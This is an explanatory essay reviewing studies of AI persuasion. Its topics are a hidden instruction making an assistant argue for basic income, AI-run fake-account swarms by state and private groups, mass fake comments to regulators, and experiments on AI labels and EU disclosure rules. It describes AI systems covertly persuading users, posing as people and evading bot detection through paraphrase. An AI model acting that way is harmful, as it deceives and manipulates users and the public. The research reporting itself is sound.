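The effect of covert persuasion was barely distinguishable from zero. On the yes-or-no measure in the third row, the margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one, so the experiment rules out a large effect but can't rule out no effect at all. The same two models had a larger effect when they argued openly, moving opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a separate test with paid participants.

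### Why the hidden effect was so small

Part of this more than tenfold gap arises because the assistant mentioned basic income to only 60% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group. If the other 40% did not change their views, the average shift among the 60% was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. That is about 1.7 times the group's average shift, but still only about a sixth of 0.36.

Velez and colleagues use a stricter calculation, counting only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The hidden instruction made these conversations 51 percentage points more common among people who answered the final survey. Dividing by 0.51 gives an effect of 0.068 SD, a little under a fifth of the open effect. Both calculations assume that the instruction affected people only through these conversations.

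After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers put an economics story and suggested economic questions on everyone's home page. The share reached 60%, which they estimate would have taken 11 more weeks without these additions.

Timing probably explains much of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, while participants in the hidden group might have read their last argument weeks earlier. In the large British study of chatbot conversations, about 40% of the effect was left after a month. If the open effect had faded at the same rate, it would have fallen to about 0.14 SD, which is two and a half times the hidden effect instead of six times. This probably overstates the role of fading, since many people in the hidden group first saw the topic in the last three weeks. Nobody knows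 how much of the open effect lasted, because Velez and colleagues cancelled their planned follow-up survey after seeing how small the hidden effect was.

Some evidence from the experiment suggests that the effect faded. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the shift was 0.099 SD, about three times the average for everyone. But these people weren't a random subset, and those who discuss money with a chatbot the day before a survey may differ from other users.

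The amount of text matters less than the table suggests. People who encountered the topic did so in just under four conversations on average, at 54 words each. That is roughly 200 words over eight weeks, close to the 212 in the open conversation. But the hidden text was weaker, since only about half of the mentions clearly argued the assigned side, and arguments against basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits. The shift was 0.057 SD among opponents of basic income, whom the assistant tried to win over, and 0.022 SD among supporters, whom it tried to dissuade.

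Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure didn't bring more persuasion. They split participants into three groups by how often their earlier conversations would have given the assistant a chance to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's views moved no further. This is only weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter. If every conversation had an equal effect, the average result implies a difference of only about 0.03 SD between the two groups, which is too small to detect reliably with groups this size.

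Attention seems to be the most important remaining difference. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a household budget can easily skip a sentence about basic income at the end of the reply. In the open conversation, the policy was the subject, and the participant had to reply to each argument.

An earlier pilot with the same assistant supports this explanation. In July 2026, the researchers gave it a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and paid participants to discuss social media with it. Compared with an assistant told to be balanced, it moved opinion by 0.17 SD, three times the estimate for people who encountered the basic income argument. The persuasion was just as covert, but participants were thinking about the topic. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and had nearly disappeared after nine. Social media and basic income are different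 subjects, so the comparison only suggests that covert persuasion can work when readers are paying attention to the subject.

A company that wanted a larger effect could instruct its assistant to raise politics more often or argue harder, but this would risk putting users off. Even with the restrained instruction, participants rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't use it any less during the eight weeks.

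### What the two experiments leave out

The chatbot result comes from paid participants using a private assistant, and it covers only one issue. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have fixed views on it and it comes up naturally when people talk about money. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A hidden campaign on abortion would therefore have far fewer chances to raise the subject, and people's opinions would also be firmer. Participants got $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations, which probably increased their exposure.

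Other features of the study may have led it to underestimate the effect. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The researchers only gave the model a written instruction to persuade, whereas a company could also train its model to do so. A commercial assistant may have years of interaction with its users, rather than four weeks. An assistant that persuaded one in a hundred of its 100 million users would change a million people's minds, at least for a while.

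We can infer much less about public posts from this result. An assistant has to wait for its user to raise a suitable subject, but the operator of fake accounts can seek out discussions of it, as the Zurich team did. One post can have thousands of readers, and several accounts can support each other. People may also be easier to sway in the first hours after a shocking event, before they have heard other views. Neither experiment tested this, since the Zurich program filtered out posts about recent events and basic income was not breaking news.

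The Zurich team started with 34 Reddit accounts, but within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling the account holders. The other 13 carried on for months, and the team reports that no user voiced suspicion that AI had written their comments. Reddit was better than its users at stopping these accounts, but a patient operator could open more.

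Other field tests provide little evidence about whether AI text changes people's opinions. Researchers have sent AI-written letters to legislators, but those experiments measured replies. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a small trial in which an AI agent fact-checked YouTube videos about dieting and the "manosphere" (online communities concerned with masculinity) and posted comments below them. YouTube removed many of the first comments, probably as spam. Some later comments received likes and agreeing replies, but the trial had no control group and didn't measure viewers' opinions. The account's profile stated that it was an AI, and one user replied to a comment with only "CHATGPT" and laughing emojis.

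Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasons that if AI could persuade as well outside experiments as inside them, political campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it to obvious effect, and he finds no sign of this. The argument is strong against the largest claims, because a method that reliably moved a fifth of voters would be hard to miss, but it is weaker against small effects. A covert campaign that moved opinion by one percentage point would be too small to distinguish from ordinary polling error, and its operators would have good reason to keep it secret.

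## False majorities made by many AI-run accounts

Persuasion experiments measure how much an argument changes a reader's views. An operator with many accounts can influence people without a good argument, because a hundred weak comments can make a policy look popular, and people who know little about an issue also judge a view by how many others hold it and how different those others seem from one another.

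Judging public opinion by the number of comments makes sense as long as the comments are independent. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 60% or 40% of a town wants a new road, then sees ten comments, eight of them in favour. Each comment in favour multiplies the odds on the 60% figure by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and each one against divides them by 1.5. If ten separate residents wrote the comments, the odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and the reader can be about 92% sure that most of the town wants the road. If one operator wrote six of the eight, the four real residents are evenly split and their comments don't favour either figure. The operator's comments can mislead the reader about public opinion without being false or well argued.

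### Identical wording used to give fakes away

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a Brookings essay by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports that a campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million comments, and a single college student who supported it used a script to send another 7 million. Only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique. Copies of just seven texts made up 38% of the total, an average of more than a million copies each, so the manipulation was easy to spot.

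To find near-copies, software cuts each comment into overlapping runs of, say, five words and checks how many runs two comments share. A method called MinHash does this with short fingerprints, which makes it fast enough for millions of comments. A 100-word comment has 96 five-word runs. Two versions still share 91 of them if a campaign changes one word in the middle, but none if a language model changes every fifth word. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of comments on US federal rules, notes that campaigns increasingly use paraphrases, shuffled sentences and model rewrites that defeat MinHash, and calls reliable detection of such rewrites an open problem. Software that compared meaning instead of wording would catch more of them, but it would also flag real supporters of a cause, who tend to make the same few points because they have read the same leaflet.

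### The argument about swarms

The best-known warning about this comes from a group of 22 researchers whose paper appeared in the journal *Science* in 2026. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents (models that operate software and carry out tasks on their own) that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, can work across platforms and need little human oversight. Their argument runs roughly like this:

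1. One operator can run thousands of such personas at once, around the clock.
2. Because the personas differ in wording, tone and timing, platforms struggle to see that they belong together.
3. The personas can find the communities that matter and win followers there.
4. Readers take them for independent people, and adjust their views to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence.

An operator could then create what the paper calls synthetic consensus. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes this as the illusion that "everyone is saying this", which can affect people even when they dispute the individual claims.

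Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and they cite a case that gives less cause for alarm. On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Russian operation in St Petersburg, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues link these results to the cost and slow pace of human work, limits that AI could help to remove. But the content may have been concentrated because a small group of committed partisans sought out that kind of material, in which case more accounts wouldn't create more people who want to read it.

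### The agent campaigns of 2026

In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported the closest case yet to a swarm. According to *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), groups in Iran, China and Israel used freely downloadable Chinese models to run hundreds of agents, in most cases after switching off the models' safeguards. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages. Much of this comes from US officials who spoke anonymously. They and the security researchers interviewed described the campaigns as crude. They attributed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to the state and two Israeli ones to private companies.

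The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, spread memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a syndicated version of the article, reports that they had nearly 80,000 followers in total during the first half of the year. Some of those followers could also be fake, and followers may not have read the posts. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) adds only that the Chinese campaign experimented with the same approach.

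One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, is the best-documented case because its co-founder, Maor Sellek, talked about it. The company's agents, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, commented on posts about Israel's coming election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. A US official spoke of thousands of accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI*, Sellek said that the company bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful. He called the project defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, and conceded that the company should have told the platforms. Arguing for both sides is consistent with that explanation, but also with an attempt to inflame the debate. Sellek has an interest in playing down the effect, but nobody has published evidence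 of a larger one, for IntelEye or for any of the other campaigns.

These campaigns support the claim that agents can run accounts from creation to posting, but they give weaker support to the claim that platforms can't keep up. Platforms also look at how and when accounts are created and how they act together, and rewriting the posts hides none of that. Meta removed most of the accounts linked to IntelEye, and Reddit had blocked most of the Zurich team's. According to *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026), X found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, some 200 of which had posted to influence the American debate about AI.

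*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the contractor Two Six Technologies of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, describes operators adapting their accounts to behave more like people and avoid automated bot detection. The study covers only accounts that its own software identified, so it probably misses the best imitators. Schroeder and colleagues expect an arms race, in which the realistic aim is to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. They also doubt that platforms will try hard enough without outside pressure, since fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue.

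AI-run accounts also need readers. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of the participants who encountered a bot chose to follow it at least once, and 54.4% of those kept following it for all three rounds. That is about 38% of everyone who encountered a bot. Participants followed it despite having some idea that it was a bot. But they were choosing within a small experimental network, and the bot steered them towards accurate beliefs. On a real platform, a new account competes with millions of others, though it can reach an existing audience by commenting under popular posts, as the Iranian and Israeli accounts tried to do.

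*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, similarly objects that experiments show locally run models produce political content cheaply, but not that a complete campaign is cheap. Effective operations still depend on networks of local people. That fits the exposed operations with the highest ratings, which had local staff.

### Do people follow an apparent majority?

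Whether many voices change people's minds is the hardest step to test. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) had participants discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several that took the same side. Those who faced several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. This is the most direct support for the swarm argument, but several agents can also supply more arguments than one, so the number of voices may not explain the effect. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) compared many sources with few at equal exposure and found no reliable advantage for many. However, its audience consisted of AI agents, so it is weak evidence about people.

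People also respond to whether others in a discussion are persuaded. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants heard arguments about eating habits alongside a second AI agent that was also a target of the arguments. When that agent gave in, participants found the case more persuasive and changed their attitudes more. When it held out to the end, their attitudes changed less than in the control group. On an open forum, some real people will usually hold out against a fake majority, which may weaken its effect.

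In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), respondents read social media posts about racial justice with either supportive or opposing comments, which is closer to what someone scrolling past a political post would see. Opposing comments lowered opinions of Black Lives Matter, but the estimate was imprecise, and supportive comments changed attitudes very little. Both kinds shifted beliefs about the commenters. After supportive comments, respondents were more likely to name progressives as the group that comments on such posts. So readers may treat a comment section as evidence about who comments there without concluding much about the country, which would considerably weaken the effect of a false majority.

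Other experiments mix AI participants into human groups without setting them a political goal. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), people and AI participants in grids of 25 chose and revised statements about a polarising topic over eight rounds. The half-AI networks ended up less polarised than the all-human ones, a result described as preliminary in the abstract. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents from 0% to 75%, as a test of the swarm argument would need to do. But the task was to agree on descriptions of abstract shapes, and the numbers of people in the five conditions (24, 21, 16, 12 and 6) suggest that each condition had only one group of 24 participants. If so, a difference between conditions could easily be luck.

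No published experiment seems to have varied the number of undisclosed AI accounts discussing a political question and measured both what readers think and what they believe others think. On current evidence, a few agents in direct conversation can exert social pressure, while the effect of a crowd of strangers in a comment section looks small and uncertain.

### Officials as the audience

A false majority can work by fooling a few officials, even if it doesn't fool the public. Politicians have long used mail to judge how much people care because writing a letter takes effort, as Kreps and Kriner point out, but a language model removes most of that effort.

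In 2020 Kreps and Kriner ran a field experiment to see whether legislators would notice AI-written letters. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3, after training on these, wrote more. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between human and AI letters. Kreps and Kriner took a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible. The reply rate for AI letters was only about 2 percentage points lower than for human ones. The rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy. On education the AI letters got slightly more replies, though that could be chance, and on policing, reproductive rights and taxes their reply rate was about 4 points lower.

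Some of the AI-written letters contained obvious mistakes, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Current models rarely make that sort of mistake, so the gap would probably be smaller today. The experiment is limited as evidence about false majorities, though, because each legislator got only four or five emails spread over several issues. It tested whether one letter passes as real, and a reply, which may be a template, doesn't show that a legislator revised an estimate of public opinion.

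### Mass comments to regulators

The closest case to a false majority with consequences comes from Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the region's air quality regulator voted 7–5 against a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, though it usually gets only a few comments on an item. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The plan would have passed if two board members had switched their votes.

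The evidence does not fully support the headline. It is unclear what part AI played in the emails. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, which would make 20,000 responses a rate of about 4%, not an absurd figure for a list of existing supporters. To verify the comments, the regulator contacted a small sample of the people named on them, and five answered. Three knew nothing of the message sent in their name, and two confirmed theirs. A sample that small is compatible with a true share of forgeries anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The board also had other reasons to vote no, including opposition from almost 40 local governments and a US attorney's threat to sue. Insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, which is plausible, but nobody can say whether they decided it.

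A Bay Area case involved fewer letters but stronger evidence of forgery. Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026), citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reports that an AI software company sent at least 85 letters opposing a similar rule, and that ten of the people named on them denied authorising them. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) identifies the platform as Speak4 and its client as a group called the Common Sense Coalition.

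New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed all 17,419 comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*, reports that about 60% were copies of one letter in favour, sent from some 9,000 internet addresses. About 4,700 others, mostly opposed, came from 17 addresses. Another 22, in the names of public officials and organisations, came from a single computer, and several of the officials said they had never written them. Torrez did not establish that AI wrote any of the comments. Rewriting them with a language model would not have changed where they came from, which is what made them suspicious.

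People can sometimes fake a majority without any text. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe how anyone commenting on a US federal rule could attach a file, claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and have that number added to the public count. Their test raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the true number was just over 164,000. On 4 September 2026, the government removed the question on the form that allowed these claims.

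### Real citizens taken for bots

Setting aside suspicious comments can also exclude real people. Torrez asked the state to set the flagged comments aside and mark them as unverified. If that covers all the form letters and everything from the 17 addresses, only about 2,400 of the 17,419 comments remain. Many of the form letters may come from people who fully agreed with them, and an advocacy website that submits letters for its supporters could send them all from very few addresses. Torrez acknowledged that he couldn't say who was responsible for any particular comment. He suggested reopening the comment period if the state can't verify the records, which would at least give real commenters a second chance.

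Schroeder and colleagues also warn that people can discredit opponents online simply by calling them bots, and that some operators may welcome exposure, because news that a debate is full of fake accounts makes people distrust everyone in it. Requiring proof of identity would help against swarms, but millions of people online have no identification, and dissidents and whistleblowers need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously, and repeating the checks periodically to make accounts harder to hijack.

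Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to discount the volume of mail and rely more on district polls and town meetings. A good poll measures opinion better than mail does, but it doesn't show who cared enough to write, and town meetings favour people with free evenings. In Southern California, two of the five people who answered the regulator had sent their emails themselves, and a board that ignored all 20,000 emails would have ignored theirs too.

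## What an AI label does to the reader

The last premise of the common worry is that disclosure would remove the harm of undisclosed AI text. Whether it would depends on how a label affects readers. A label can tell them who or what wrote a text, make them doubt its claims, make the text less persuasive, or change how they judge other texts that have no label. Each effect can happen without the others. For example, a reader can accept that a model wrote an article, trust it a little less, and still adopt its conclusion.

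### Readers believe the label, even a false one

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest. In the AI group, 94.6% believed the label, as did 89.3% of the human-expert group, whose label was false. Of those given no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the others weren't sure, so a truthful label would have told most of them something new.

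AI labels similarly affect how people see images. In *It Works When It Works*, a pair of experiments on political pictures, labels made people think humans were less involved in making an image, whether or not AI had made it. Labels convey a source well, but readers can't tell when a label is wrong.

### Doubt falls on true and false claims alike

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true, written by journalists or by ChatGPT. An AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 points for a label calling a headline false. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, so the AI label didn't help readers tell them apart. It was also similar for human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled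 as AI-generated.

In their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, they tried to find out why. They told some participants that "AI-generated" meant AI had polished a journalist's article, others that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and others that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings only for people who got the last explanation or none, so readers apparently take a bare label to mean full automation. Most of the flagged opinion pieces in the big American newspapers mixed human and AI writing, so a bare label on them would probably overstate the model's part. According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", which gives writers a reason to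 choose the mildest term they can defend.

Most label experiments recruit people who sign up for online surveys. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample, 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by randomly selecting addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and interest in learning more by 0.10 on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for basic income or on general worry about misinformation.

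Half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news before they read the article. Among them, the label lowered the article's rated accuracy by only about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 among the rest. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the penalty has probably shrunk as people have got used to the technology. Familiarity may also explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no loss of rated accuracy, since their participants came from an online panel whose members know AI text well. Their label also described the model as an expert, which could have offset some of the distrust.

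### Persuasion barely changes

The messages in Gallegos's experiment raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labelled as AI-written raised support by 1.04 points less than those labelled as human-written and 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones, but chance could explain both differences. The comparison with unlabelled messages matters more for policy, because human writing would normally carry no label. Older participants were an exception and responded less well to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

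Some earlier research suggested that an AI label does make text less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that such ratings of political messages don't reliably track changes in opinion. A study described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* is stronger evidence because it measured beliefs. After 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, belief in the theories fell more among those who thought they were talking to a human.

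Gallegos and colleagues designed their study to detect a difference of 3 points. If a label reduced a message's persuasive effect by a tenth, the difference would be about one point, which a study of this size would usually miss. Their result is good evidence against a large protective effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

### A test designed to rule effects out

The most direct test of the European Union's approach ran in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system took effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Everyone used the same chatbot, which had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen.

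| What participants saw | Rise in support, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| The EU's "AI generated" badge, on a card before the chat and in a banner during it | 13.1 points |
| The same badge, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The badge's card told people that they were about to talk to "an AI chatbot, not a person", and they had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds. Afterwards, 97.8% correctly remembered the label.

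A non-significant difference between two groups shows only that chance could have produced it. An experiment with twenty people would nearly always find no significant difference, even if labels worked very well. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any effect is small. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect they would care about, here 3.7 points. They then test two assumptions separately, that the label lowers persuasion by at least that much and that it raises persuasion by at least that much. They can conclude that any effect is smaller than 3.7 points only if the data contradict both.

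The equivalence test checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen limits. In a model that allows for differences between issues, the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so it passed easily. The limits were fairly generous, since a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's effect, or 3.2 points, would still have counted as equivalent. The interval is more informative than the test result because it makes a loss of more than about 2 points, or a sixth of the effect, unlikely.

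The same limits apply only loosely to Gallegos's study, because they were not chosen for it. The interval comparing the AI label with no label runs from −1.73 to 1.96, well inside the limits. Among participants who believed their label, the interval comparing AI with human authorship runs from −3.74 to 0.10, extending just outside them.

### Naming the author and naming the motive

Participants in the third group saw a box with the words "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The text below it named the position the chatbot had been told to promote, quoted its instructions, and revealed that it had been told not to admit it was trying to persuade them. This cut persuasion roughly in half, by 6.8 points, compared with no disclosure. Estimated persuasion was lower on all 60 issues.

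The AI label gave people almost no new information. In every group, including the one without a disclosure, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one. By contrast, the chatbot had instructions to hide its motive. Once people knew the motive, they reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure, so leaving early can't explain the smaller persuasive effect.

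Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their result doesn't cover posts in a feed. Their participants already knew they were using a chatbot, so the badge told them less than a label on a column or post would tell readers. Gallegos's experiment is closer to that case. Most readers who saw no label didn't think AI had written the message, yet telling readers that it had didn't make the message less persuasive. Knowing who wrote an argument seems to matter little when it is clear and full of facts, but readers who know that someone set out to change their mind have a reason to check it.

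The intent disclosure combined a stated aim, quoted instructions and an order to conceal the aim, so nobody can say which caused most of its effect. The order to conceal might have put people off any speaker, human or machine. The researchers also chose issues on which chatbots had been unusually persuasive, and people may stop noticing the warning after seeing it many times. But participants had to chat for at least two rounds, whereas in a real campaign some people would read the warning and leave, so it could be more protective than the experiment suggests. Even with the warning, the chatbot moved opinion by 6.3 points.

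### What happens to items without a label

Fact-checking research has found that when some false stories carry a warning, people can trust the unmarked ones more. This is called the implied truth effect. If AI labels work the same way, labeling some AI text would lead readers to trust undisclosed AI text more.

The evidence that labelling some AI content makes unlabelled content seem more authentic comes mostly from images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. Some participants saw labels on three of those six. Belief that the pictured event had happened fell by about 0.27 SD for labelled posts and rose by 0.057 SD, about a fifth as much, for unlabelled ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, also found this effect. *It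 Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of it.

Even a fifth adds up, because it applies to every unlabelled item. On the German study's scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in an AI image by 0.091, while belief in an unlabelled AI image rose by 0.011. At those rates, total belief in AI images would rise if fewer than about one in nine carried a label (0.011 / 0.102). This estimate is rough because the gain for AI images alone could easily be chance (the gain for real photographs was clearer), and people who rarely saw a label would probably react to it less. Low coverage is realistic, though, since almost none of the writers in Russell's newspaper audit had disclosed any AI use.

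In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to rate true and false claims, each with a real or an AI-made picture. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI pictures when the pictures were labelled, and 82.1% when they were not. But labelling also made them doubt true claims with AI pictures more, and made them more likely to believe false claims with human-made photographs. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, because they treated information about how a picture was made as information about whether the claim was true.

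Altay and Gilardi found no significant gain for unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments. In the second, the estimated gain was 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11, while the label lowered a headline's rating by 0.11 points. That interval includes both zero and a gain as large as the label's own effect, so the question remains open for text.

### The price of admitting it

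Labels also affect how readers see the writer. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann with more than 3,000 participants. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even if they had already suspected it, because the use seemed less legitimate.

An AI label can lower readers' opinion of the writer without lowering their opinion of the text. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), participants read human-written pieces that the researchers credited to a person, to a person with AI help, or to AI. People who thought AI had played a part felt more negatively about the creator, but their judgments of the content didn't change. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) likewise found an "AI penalty" for messages written by a person with AI assistance and for messages written by AI alone. Together with the persuasion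 results, this means an honest label can lose the writer some trust while giving the reader little protection.

Undisclosed AI use doesn't reduce trust as long as nobody notices it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, readers did not generally trust unlabelled posts less when a model had reworked them. Long, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that audiences didn't suspect AI in professional-quality health messages when nobody told them. The main risk is later exposure. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) warns that readers may credit a person with the text and then change their view of that person when they learn about the AI. If exposure reduces trust three times as much as admitting AI use at the start, a writer who cares only about reputation will stay silent whenever the chance of being caught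 is below one in three.

Better disclosures might reduce the penalty, though they probably wouldn't remove it. Altay and Gilardi cite a study in which readers trusted AI-labelled news articles less, but the loss was much smaller when the article listed the sources the AI had used. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises a study by Li and Lu, who found that people responded better to AI-made news images when the stated reason was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money or when there was only a simple disclaimer. Even so, people trusted the news organisation less when it used AI-made images than when it used photographs. The penalty may also fade with time. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that it arises where readers believe that only some texts are AI-written, and it could weaken if they came to assume that nearly every writer uses a model.

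### A right to know, or protection?

People can want to know who wrote a text even if the answer wouldn't change their opinion of the policy. Most participants in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment wanted AI-generated news to be labeled. Höltervennhoff's focus groups also considered labels helpful, though they were wary of how labels would work in practice. From this point of view, the lower interest that Wang and colleagues measured looks like a benefit, since readers who prefer human writing can choose it only if labels identify AI text.

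Critics of labels can reply that lawmakers mostly justify them as a defence against deception, and that they work badly as one. Labels leave persuasion almost unchanged and make true claims less believable. People who run networks of fake accounts won't label their posts, so the loss of credibility falls on people who are honest about using AI.

Supporters can accept all of this and still defend labels as information. That information has to be right, though, and a bare label leads readers to assume that AI did everything. The right to know supports saying how much the model did, which usually only the writer can report. It also supports disclosing who is behind a message and what they want, which matters at least as much to a reader as which tool produced the wording. For those who care mainly about protection, there is experimental evidence in favor of the same disclosure. Rauchfleisch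 and Jungherr accept that a stated purpose is only as reliable as the person stating it, and want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also see a drawback for legitimate campaigns, because participants who learned the chatbot's purpose thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties against it.

For public health agencies and others with accurate messages, the best remedy for false AI content may be to label it as false or manipulated rather than as AI-generated. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested labels on misleading AI images with 7,579 Americans in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In their first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 SD and a "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 SD. The "AI-Generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share the post. Altay and Gilardi found a similar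 pattern when they compared AI labels with "false" labels. However, someone has to check a claim before labeling it false, while an AI label can be applied automatically using a watermark.

In all of these experiments, people judged messages, posts or conversations one by one. Labelling each of a hundred AI comments might stop readers from counting them as a hundred citizens, even if the labels did not weaken the arguments. But a platform would have to identify the comments itself before it could label them.

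## Disclosure rules and whether they are followed

Experiments on AI labels start with the label in place, but in public debate someone has to attach it. Lawmakers in the European Union, China and the United States have tried to decide who. They can put the duty on the company that runs the model, the publisher of the text, or the platform that carries it. Most of these lawmakers had fake videos in mind, and much political text falls outside every rule.

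### The EU's rule for model makers

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer an AI system under their own name, to mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can read, and to make the marks detectable. This has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched from that date. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July gave older systems until 2 December, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, wrote on 1 December that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to mark everything they produce from the next day.

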